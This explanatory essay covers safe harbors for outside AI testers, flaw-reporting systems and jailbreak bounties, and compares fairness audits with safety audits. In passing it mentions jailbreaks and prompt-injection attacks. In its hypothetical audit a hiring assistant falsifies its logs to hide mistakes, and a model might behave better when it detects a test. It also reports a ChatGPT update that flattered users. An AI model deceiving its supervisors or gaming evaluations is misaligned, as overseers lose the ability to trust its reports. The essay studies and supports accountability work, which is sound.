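Twenty of the 23 authors came from 11 American universities. The others were Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), Aviya Skowron of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly suspended. None of the 23 listed an affiliation with METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research.

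The letter drew on ideas from three groups. The Algorithmic Justice League had proposed bug bounties for algorithmic harms in a report that Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji helped write. The Hacking Policy Council had asked governments to extend legal protection to people who red-team AI. Researchers concerned with frontier models had called for more outside scrutiny of these models, and two of them, Bucknall and Trager, had suggested a special API for research, with independent review of who could use it. In 2023, people with these different concerns had mostly written to NTIA separately.

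More than 150 people had signed the letter when Mearian wrote about it. Soon after, ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reported more than 300 signatories, whom it described as researchers, academics, creatives, journalists and legal professionals. The total eventually passed 350.

Mearian names two of them: Dhanaraj Thakur, research director at the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Subhabrata Majumdar, president of ARVA, so fairness and security research were both represented. Mearian also mentions executives from Mozilla and Hugging Face, but nobody from a safety organization. So few names are weak evidence that safety organizations stayed away, and the signature totals are not broken down by field.

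Individual signatures commit only the people who sign, but ARVA endorsed the letter as an organization. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues argued in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that a company that starts accepting reports of harmful flaws may have to put in place the staff and procedures to fix them. They took this idea from the Algorithmic Justice League's work on bounties.

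In October 2024, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk Longpre (2024) gave to a friendly audience of safety researchers. Longpre said that many of them did excellent work and had connections to the leading labs, but that less well-connected researchers were afraid of breaking the terms of service. If so, well-connected safety researchers had less to gain from the proposal than, for example, a graduate student at a small university.

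### What researchers said was going wrong

The authors listed the complaints that kept coming up in informal discussions with colleagues. They did not say how many people made each one, and they withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity. But the complaints explain how a rule that companies rarely enforce could still change what people study.

A researcher often uses the same account for several projects. If a company closes the account over one risky test, the other projects stop too. Many researchers therefore waited to see what happened to the first person to try such a test, then stayed within the limits that person had established.

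Some researchers also chose safer subjects. They might try a mild attack on a model's safeguards instead of a more dangerous one, or study text instead of offensive images. This distorts the published record, since researchers have the most reason to avoid the flaws most likely to upset a company.

Several companies ran official programs that gave chosen researchers access or free credits, but applicants might never hear back. Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" that knowing an OpenAI employee helped. They acknowledge that some companies may have had too many applications and too few people to read them.

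Researchers who found a flaw were unsure what to do next. Some shared their results only with close contacts, which made the work harder for others to repeat. A safe harbor can do little about another worry Longpre described in the FAR.AI talk, that criticizing a company would hurt people's chances of getting a job there.

The fear of lawsuits was based mostly on examples from other settings. Longpre and colleagues cited threats against security researchers, the conduct of social media companies, and OpenAI's hacking allegation against the *New York Times*. They had a stronger case for protecting accounts, because they knew of suspensions at four AI companies.

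The paper lists dozens of published attacks on these models and describes enforcement as often lax, so a skeptic could question whether researchers needed more protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) answered in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for Congress, that much of this work came from labs with direct connections to the companies. They thought thousands of other researchers might be unwilling to take the risk.

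Fear of lawsuits plausibly deters AI researchers, but a survey would have made the case better. Longpre and colleagues had no count of AI researchers who had been deterred. They cite a 2023 Ars Technica report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue.

### Seven companies' rules in early 2024

The written policies were easier to check. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies, looking both at what each promised researchers and at how it treated users it accused of breaking the rules:

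| Company and model | What its safe harbor covered | Explained its enforcement in detail | Gave users any reasons | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security and some model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | Unclear | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | Nothing | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Security and privacy only | No | No | No |
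| Midjourney, version 6 | Nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No legal promise, but it allowed adversarial testing | No | No | No |

Google's entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself, crediting the company with a safe harbor in one place and listing none in another.

A "security only" promise did not cover someone who got the model to produce hate speech. Cohere came closest to allowing such work. Its users could attack the model if they immediately reported any forbidden output and used that output only to document the test.

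Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding could therefore withdraw the researcher's protection.

Some terms seemed aimed at copyright research in particular. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Under Meta's license for Llama 2, people could lose access if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

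OpenAI welcomed outside evaluation of its products, including for bias, in its publication policy, but its usage policy forbade many of the requests a tester would have to make. Longpre and colleagues emailed the company to ask how it reconciled the two policies and got no reply.

### A promise not to sue

Under the draft legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who did good-faith research within its published rules. It would make four specific commitments:

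- to bring no claim under the copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks
- to treat the testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws
- to waive any of its own terms that forbade the research, for that research only
- to make it known that the work was in good faith if somebody else sued the researcher

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and usually keep them confidential for an agreed period. They could not damage systems or harm users. If they came across somebody's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

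The most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Anyone could compare the researcher's conduct with the published rules, and if the company still sued, the researcher could argue in court that they had followed them. That might take an expensive lawyer, as it might under the Knight Institute's bill for platform research.

Because a company can waive its own claims but cannot stop a prosecutor, Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, provide a safe harbor for tests that might produce illegal content. They focused on American law and left other countries to future work.

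### A promise not to close accounts

The technical safe harbor is harder to design, because a company has to distinguish researchers from criminals when both enter much the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith research and to reinstate any researcher they had punished by mistake. Companies would also promise not to restrict a project merely because the results might hurt their interests.

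They suggested two ways of doing this. In the first, companies would let trusted universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who gets research access. Each partner would issue API keys and be responsible for any misuse, which the company could trace to the partner through the key. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The paper proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program through which companies were already donating computing credits.

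This would take the choice of researchers away from the company's staff, but the company would still choose the partners. The paper acknowledges that the company could pick a few friendly ones and leave out its critics. A university that has to answer for misuse might also turn down the riskiest projects.

The second way was for companies that wanted to keep control over access. They would publish their criteria, answer applications within a fixed time and explain their decisions. A researcher who lost an account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Other researchers could see the decisions and put pressure on a company that kept blocking legitimate work.

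In practice the two would probably overlap. An appendix to the paper sketches a system in which researchers register their projects in advance and can appeal if the company suspends them anyway, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

### What would have happened to Reid Southen?

Southen's case shows how much the proposal would have changed. Working with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he found that simple prompts could make Midjourney produce pictures that looked nearly identical to copyrighted images, even when the user had not asked for a copy.

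Under the existing rules, Midjourney banned Southen within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. In VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, Southen says he had by then lost three accounts, at a cost of nearly $300. Midjourney gave no warning or justification. Longpre and colleagues note that suspended users got no refund and had difficulty opening another account, because companies also blocked credit cards and email addresses. According to Southen, Midjourney then changed its terms, without telling users, to blame them for infringing images.

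Under the proposed system, Southen would first have registered his name, his account, his affiliation, the forbidden subjects he meant to test and a timetable. When Midjourney's software flagged his prompts, an employee would have looked up the registration and checked whether he belonged to a recognized research institution, whether the prompts matched his plan, and whether he had broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without telling the company first.

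If all the answers were satisfactory, Midjourney would normally have left the account alone. If it still had doubts, it could have suspended him, but it would have had to explain why to his institution. He could then have appealed.

But Southen might have failed two of the three tests. He was an artist, and the paper lists no institution for him. He also posted his results so quickly that Midjourney might have had little time to respond, even if he had warned it. The scheme the paper sketches would not have protected an account without a valid registration, so Southen, the best-known victim in the paper, could have lost his account under it.

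A sympathetic nonprofit could have solved the first problem by vouching for him. The second problem is more fundamental. Delaying publication makes sense when criminals could exploit a flaw, but if an image generator copies artists' work, secrecy protects hardly anyone except the company, and the artists would rather know at once. The same is true of many findings about discrimination. A disclosure rule that suits a data leak may therefore not suit the fairness researchers the letter was also meant to protect.

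### Could a criminal claim to be a researcher?

Companies might fear that anyone caught making malware would claim it was research. The proposal addresses this fear well for lawsuits, because nobody would get immunity in advance and a person who claimed protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. A criminal can easily claim good intentions, but will rarely have reported the flaw to the company and kept it confidential. The proposal would not legalize conduct that is already illegal.

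Judging good faith after the fact works less well for account suspensions than for legal claims. A company that sees someone extracting working malware from its model has to act before it knows who the person is, and a finding of bad faith a month later would come too late. Registration helps because the company can immediately check the person's name and research plan, but a registered researcher could still misuse access or lose control of a key.

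Klyman and colleagues told Congress that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This is too strong, because a published jailbreak might help people less capable than a foreign intelligence service, which may not need it. The 23-author paper is more careful, conceding that the proposal needs a fuller answer to its critics and that the balance of benefits and misuse should be studied empirically.

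The balance also depends on what is being tested. A salary experiment that goes badly gives criminals nothing useful, but a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could itself produce dangerous instructions. Testing models for bioweapon risks also raises a separate dispute over who should be allowed to do it.

### Did the letter promise too much?

The letter's wording gave company lawyers another reason to hesitate. It described a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research. Indemnifying someone usually means covering their losses, which can include their legal costs when a third party sues them. Read literally, the wording seemed to mean that if an artist sued a tester for publishing a model's copy of the artist's work, the model's developer should cover the tester's losses.

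The paper's draft commitments were much more modest. The developer itself would not sue the tester. If the artist sued, the developer would only make known that the research was in good faith, and the tester would still have to pay for a lawyer.

The March version of the paper also used "indemnifying" in its abstract. The version that appeared at a machine-learning conference in July, *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), used "protecting" instead, which fits the draft terms better. A company could reasonably have refused the letter's promise and still accepted the paper's, though a researcher with no money would have preferred the letter's.

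### How the companies responded

OpenAI made the clearest concession before the public campaign began. In late January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of these phrases was still unclear, but no other company in their comparison had come as close to a full legal safe harbor.

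When the letter appeared, OpenAI and Google had no immediate comment for Mearian. Sayash Kapoor, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat that most of the companies they had approached were willing to talk, but none had made a firm commitment. By June, Klyman and colleagues reported that some companies supported the idea but had cautious legal teams, and that several had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

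Anthropic later offered a bounty for new "universal" jailbreaks, attacks that work across many requests, if they could expose weaknesses in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. The bounty went beyond ordinary security research, but it covered only the severe risks that worry safety organizations. Someone who got Claude to give racist advice would not have qualified.

In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside testers. They named only Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic as offering some protection beyond security research, and OpenAI covered academic safety research only in limited cases. Google and Meta protected security research, but Meta still had sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Midjourney was not listed as offering protection.

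Later evidence does not suggest that the two requests succeeded. In November 2025 the terms of ChatGPT and Claude still banned jailbreaking, though Google's did not. When HackerOne launched its ready-made promise in January 2026, it named no company that had adopted it. The 2025 review of chatbot terms did not include Meta, Midjourney or Grok's developer, xAI, and the 2024 comparison also omitted xAI.

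Meanwhile, developers were expanding access for people they had invited. OpenAI says outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models, and it attributes the benefits to "sustained relationships" built on trust. This does not help critics who have no relationship with the company, and one of the letter's main complaints was that companies choose their own evaluators.

### From a request to a demand for legislation

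The campaign began by asking for voluntary promises, but within four months some of its leaders were asking Congress to act. In their June 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues proposed adding a safe harbor for generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The act's existing protection for social media research probably would not have covered a service such as OpenAI's API. They also wanted the Defense Department's planned bug bounty for AI models to pay for reports of unsafe behavior as well as security flaws.

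Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (October 2024) found that Britain and the United States had included researcher access in non-binding policy frameworks but had not required companies to provide it. In their 2025 brief, Klyman and colleagues concluded that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

The argument changed with the audience. Mearian's account of the letter emphasized bias, copyright and fake intimate images. In the memo to Congress, Klyman and colleagues warned instead that researchers were not allowed to test whether someone could jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in ways that threatened national security, and that AI might give China and Russia a strategic advantage. Both arguments supported the same proposal because the safe harbor was meant to cover any flaw in a model.

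## The 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws

Even if every company had agreed to the 2024 letter and protected researchers from lawsuits and account bans, a researcher who found a flaw might still not have known whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, addressed this problem. It repeated the demand for protection and proposed a standard report, bounties, and a central body to pass reports on. Longpre and Appel, the paper's joint first authors, write that many researchers report nothing, while others tell only one developer.

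The paper came out of an online workshop in October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that he had once tested software for a living, under settled rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. But when he found flaws in AI models, he wrote a paper and put it online. If a flaw lay in a developer's API, it was unclear whether to warn only the developer or also the companies that had built products on it.

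The 12 speakers included fairness researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji, several security specialists, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody from METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told them that real examples of abandoned research would help in lobbying for legal protection. The 2024 campaign had too few such examples.

### Why one flaw can affect many developers

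Software companies often share a flaw because they use the same faulty component, and whoever maintains that component can fix it for all of them. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Appel explains that AI models can share a flaw without sharing any code if they have learned from similar data or have similar designs. Each developer then has to find its own repair. Other companies may also have built a flawed model into their products, often without the public knowing.

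Reporting a flaw to one developer does little to help the others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors. Under the usual rules, a researcher may publish once the company has fixed the flaw, but if the same trick still works on other chatbots, criminals can use the article to attack them.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to reproduce than ordinary software bugs, because a chatbot may answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth.

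### A form, a promise, a bounty and a center

The proposed AI Flaw Report records which system the tester used and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it, and which policy it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the tester should also state how often the bad answer appears. A checklist covers the tester's obligations to harm no users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly.

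Companies would adopt ready-made legal language, promising not to sue unless there was evidence that a tester had broken their published rules. They would also protect testers' accounts, as the 2024 letter had asked.

They would also pay for reports through flaw bounties, which are bug bounties with a wider scope. A tester could earn money for finding discrimination or dangerous advice as well as a security hole. Many companies offered only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel want each company to have a reporting system that lets even anonymous testers talk to the staff trying to reproduce the flaw.

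The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including other developers and the suppliers of training data. It would also keep a public record of known flaws and developers' responses. Longpre told Stanford HAI that reports otherwise tend to disappear into a company's inbox or turn into public shaming on social media, and that neither reliably gets the flaw fixed. The paper also urges governments buying AI to favor systems that outsiders have evaluated, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes.

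### An invented case: the missing comma

Icelanders write decimals with a comma, so a medicine label might say "2,5 ml". Imagine that a pharmacist in Reykjavik sees a chatbot tell a parent to give 25 ml. She puts 200 questions about doses to chatbots from three companies, first in Icelandic and then in English. Her report might look like this:

| Field | What the pharmacist writes |
|---|---|
| System | Free web chatbots of companies A, B and C, with version names, used from Iceland |
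| Time | March 3 to 5, with the time of every answer |
| Description | In Icelandic, the chatbot sometimes drops the decimal comma and gives ten times the right dose |
| How to reproduce | The 200 questions, all the answers, and the correct doses from the package leaflets |
| How often | Icelandic: 18 wrong doses from A, 24 from B, 2 from C. English: 1 from A, 0 from B, 1 from C |
| Policy violated | Each company's statement that its chatbot supports Icelandic |
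| Tags | Health, language, no known injury, no attacker needed |

Without a center, she would have to find three reporting channels and hope that each accepted this kind of flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling out the forms for a flaw that affects a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

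With a center, she would send the report once. The center would forward it to all three companies, and perhaps to a clinic whose app runs on A's model. A might discover that its software had stripped commas from the Icelandic training text. B might block questions about doses in Icelandic until it had fixed the flaw. C could not conclude much from two errors against one, so it would have to run a larger test. Nobody could exploit this flaw, so the center would have little reason to keep it secret and good reason to warn Icelandic parents immediately.

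### Counting failures

The same form would work for different kinds of findings. Born and colleagues could enter their salary questions and the average gap between men and women. A security researcher could enter a web page containing a hidden instruction and the share of attempts in which it made a chatbot leak a file. A safety organization could enter a task and the share of runs in which a model lied to its supervisors. In each case, the tester claims that a model does something it shouldn't at a certain rate, under conditions that others can repeat.

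*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed extending the rules for reporting software security flaws to other kinds of flaws in AI. In August 2024, organizers at the DEF CON hacker conference tried this on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave OLMo deliberately ambitious documentation and offered bounties to anyone who could show that the model fell short of it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part, submitting 200 reports and earning $7,400 in total.

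Many of the hackers submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. One example is enough to report an ordinary security flaw, but the judges already knew that OLMo sometimes failed, and wanted evidence of a systematic problem. They began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a demonstrated pattern. Jailbreaks then came in so fast that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to demonstrate patterns and earned $2,350. Fairness researchers, who use paired tests, were already used to having to demonstrate a pattern.

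The trial also exposed a weakness in judging a model against its documentation. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The organizers then added a statement to the documentation that the model was not meant for that use. Such a statement may help a company choose a model, but a similar one about medicine would do little for the Icelandic parents, since hardly anybody reads the documentation before asking a chatbot a question.

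### A salary gap has no patch

Developers can probably fix the missing comma problem, even if each company has to find its own solution. The salary gap is harder to fix. A developer could train the model to ignore names or to give everybody the higher figure, but either change could affect other answers. As with COMPAS, somebody also has to decide what counts as fair. A flaw report can't settle that, but it can prove that the gap exists and give the developer a test to run on the next model.

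Some flaws are also hard to report because the evidence is spread across many people. A rejected loan applicant can report suspected discrimination, but cannot see other applicants' results. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that flaw disclosure usually deals with one report at a time, and so would miss such patterns. They want somebody to collect many people's experiences of one system and act when a pattern appears. Their model is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, where a cluster of heart inflammation cases leads to an investigation even though a single case may mean nothing.

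Users did something like this informally in April 2025, when they complained online that an update to ChatGPT flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. That flaw affected almost everybody and made for funny posts. A flaw that affected only Icelandic speakers would probably have attracted much less attention, which is a good reason to have a proper system for collecting reports. Such a system would still depend on people noticing that something is wrong, so finding a hidden salary gap would still require a paired test.

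### What companies will accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The policies that did mention them favored traditional security. All nine that addressed unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 policies and out of scope in 12. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, were in scope in one and out of scope in six. Most of these companies would therefore probably have rejected the pharmacist's report. Amazon explained that such problems have "no clear application security impact". This is true, and it is why the 2025 proposal called for a wider scope.

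OpenAI has since moved some way towards a flaw bounty. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It mainly covers AI agents, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around account restrictions. The company may also pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The pharmacist could make a decent case under that rule, but the salary researchers probably could not, because their finding has no discrete fix.

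That program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs a private bounty for those that defeat its biology safeguards. It doubled the top reward to $50,000 in July 2026. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the only response was automated.

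The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks also come with secrecy agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these do not clearly allow a tester to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. A company can therefore pay for a report and stop it from reaching others who need it, which defeats the purpose of the 2025 plan. Anthropic has shown that secrecy agreements aren't necessary by running an unpaid program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that requires none and lets testers tell other affected companies.

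Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that hosted Longpre's talk in 2024. He and Barton-Cooper now want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to respond. Their proposal is similar to the coordination center, and it shows that at least one safety organization is pressing for better treatment of outside testers. But the clearinghouse would handle only jailbreaks, so it would not help the pharmacist.

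### FLARE-AI and the missing center

On July 1, 2026, Longpre and others released FLARE-AI, a free website that is the closest thing to a center that accepts every kind of flaw. They consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A user answers as few as six required questions, and the software suggests who should receive the report. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site does not accept the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

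When FLARE-AI launched, it was a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it. By default it doesn't store reports, which protects testers and gives hackers less to steal but also prevents the site from keeping the public record of repairs that the 2025 proposal called for.

One of its links goes to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated repairs between software companies for decades. Staff there will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This could work well for a hidden-instruction attack. But CERT's own reporting form is for vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether CERT would handle a wrong dose or a salary gap. The AI Incident Database accepts a wider range of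 reports, but it publishes incidents and does not coordinate repairs.

There is little evidence yet of how much people use the new channels. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's older security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month. Zhu and colleagues gave no count of reports when they launched FLARE-AI, and its designers have left it to later research to test whether the system leads people to report more flaws.

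## What each group means by an AI audit

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for audits in two places. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), one passage concerned fair decisions by public bodies and the other the safety of AI. An official working on public benefits might have asked whether software wrongly rejected a family's application, while one working on safety might have asked whether a model could help someone do serious damage. The paper criticizes how often laws require audits without clearly defining them.

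The groups campaigning for independent AI audits mean different things by "audit". Fairness researchers usually mean a test of how a system in use treats different groups. Safety organizations usually mean an examination of a frontier model and the company behind it. Security researchers talk more about testing than auditing, but when Trail of Bits asked NTIA for audits, it wanted assessors to check a maker's claims. That is closer to what safety organizations mean.

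| | Fairness researchers | Safety organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A deployed system in its setting, such as a hiring tool at one employer | A model, released or not, and its developer |
| Question | Whom does it harm? | What could go badly wrong, and would the safeguards hold? |
| Yardstick | Equal treatment, often with a number taken from discrimination law | The developer's claims and risk thresholds, and such safety standards as exist |
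| Access needed | Results for each group, or the freedom to run paired tests | Model internals, unreleased models, company records and staff |
| Result | A measured gap between groups | A judgment about risk, or about whether the company's claims are true |

There are exceptions. Brundage and colleagues want their company-wide audits to cover some social harms, and *Gender Shades* tested face software without studying any particular customer's use of it. But the standards still differ, because a fairness researcher can often hold a company to a rule it did not write, whereas developers have usually written the rules for severe risks themselves.

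The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An assessor might check, for example, whether a biology exam measures a model's ability to help make a weapon or only its general knowledge of microbes. The forum concedes that technical standards for this work don't exist yet. Its report excludes "broader AI auditing practices", so it doesn't cover work such as a bias audit of a hiring tool.

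### Who controls the examination?

*Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, sorts assessments by how narrow their question is and how independent the examiner is. They range from an open search for unforeseen harms to a single measurement, and both groups use the whole range. OpenAI's testers explored GPT-4o for new risks without a fixed list, and civil-rights groups interview people a system might affect. A single measurement is the easiest to act on, because anyone can compare it with a limit, but it can miss most of the harm.

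An audit's independence depends on who picks the systems and the questions, who controls what the public sees, and whether the examiner hopes to keep working with the company. Bogen put METR's early work with developers at the low end of independence, and noted that METR itself had warned against mistaking that work for meaningful oversight. METR's 2026 assessment at Anthropic would probably rank higher, though Anthropic still controlled access and redactions.

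Two audits of hiring software show how much the auditor's contract matters. HireVue hired an auditing firm, then made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. The report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced its wording. HireVue's competitor pymetrics worked with academics who published their contract and their plan for the audit. Pymetrics could remove proprietary information but could not edit the findings. Other scholars still saw a conflict of interest.

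Journalists and academics who work without the company's help are at the independent end. Bogen also puts some examiners working under a legal order in this group. The Justice Department's settlement of a case against Meta over discriminatory housing ads required an outside reviewer to check the company's ad delivery against agreed measures. Meta proposed the reviewer, the government could object, and a court would settle disputes about access. The reviewer had access inside the company that did not depend on its goodwill, which few AI auditors of either type have.

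Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, classify auditors differently, by whether they have a contractual tie to the company. Auditors with one are "internal", even if the law describes them as independent, and those without one are "external". External auditors choose their own targets but struggle to get information, a combination that suits fairness researchers better than safety organizations.

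Birhane and colleagues also asked whether audits change anything. They collected 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022 and looked at audits by journalists, regulators, campaigners, law firms and consultants. Only some of these audits led to results such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes one that did, the British privacy regulator's case against TikTok, which ended in a fine for misusing children's data, partly because the regulator had the power to issue fines.

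Most auditors have to persuade somebody else to act. Birhane and colleagues therefore treat publicity and advocacy as part of the audit. They think an auditor should decide why to do the audit and what it should achieve, as well as how to measure the system. This approach suits ProPublica better than METR, which has to keep working with the companies it examines.

### One hiring assistant, two audits

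Suppose a retailer buys a hiring assistant that a software firm built on a frontier model. The assistant reads applications, chooses who gets an interview, writes to everyone else and keeps a log for the retailer's staff.

A fairness auditor asks for the results by sex. The assistant has advanced 120 of 400 women, or 30%, and 180 of 400 men, or 45%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

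0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67.

Under a long-standing federal guideline, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. To reach 0.8, the assistant would have had to advance 36% of the women, 24 more than it did. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio alone does not establish whether the employer broke the law.

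The ratio also doesn't show the size of the sample. If only 20 women and 20 men had applied, and the assistant had advanced six women and nine men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain a difference of three people. Chance would be a very poor explanation if 400 of each had applied and advanced at the same rates.

A safety organization would want to know whether the assistant deceives its supervisors. Suppose the organization runs 300 trials in which the assistant mistakenly rejects somebody and could hide the mistake by editing the log, and the assistant never does so.

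This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. For a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in fewer than about 1% of such situations. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. If the assistant makes 50,000 such mistakes a year across all its customers, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 500 falsified logs. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 clean trials.

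The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. An assessor learns less from 300 versions of one story than from 300 different situations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass every trial and still falsify logs in real use.

The two auditors are measuring different things, so neither can answer the other's question by running more of the same tests. An assistant that never tampers with its log may accurately record that it advanced women at two-thirds the rate of men, and one with a perfect impact ratio may falsify its log every week.

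The results also differ in what they apply to. If the software firm sells the same assistant to a hospital, the applicants, the jobs and perhaps the interview cutoff will change, and the impact ratio may change with them, so the retailer's figure is weak evidence about the hospital. But a tendency to deceive supervisors might well persist from one customer to the next, so a safety organization would soon want to examine the model itself and ask its developer how it was trained.

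### What testing from outside cannot show

Both auditors could have done their work without examining the model's internals. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such audits leave too much hidden. Three of them worked at Apollo Research.

Their basic point is that a finite number of questions cannot guarantee how a model will answer the rest, unless the auditor assumes something more about the model. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but finding none may only mean that the auditor asked the wrong questions. Other problems follow from seeing only the answers:

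- A model that looks safe may depend entirely on a filter that the next customer switches off.
- A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason from stereotypes.
- A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw alone.
- A language model's explanation of its decision may not match how it reached the decision, so asking the hiring assistant why it rejected somebody settles little.

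An auditor with full access can search for failures much more efficiently by using the model's internals to work out which inputs will cause them. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability remains after safety training, or check the model's internals for information about the user. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot suspected of flattering people's politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservatives from liberals, that is better evidence against such flattery than any number of neutral answers.

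This would be less conclusive for the hiring assistant. First names reveal most applicants' sex, so the model almost certainly encodes that information, but the auditor would still have to find out whether it affects the decision. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results, which they call "outside-the-box" information. Fairness researchers have good reason to want this too, because researchers searching public training data have found hateful and abusive material that nobody had noticed before.

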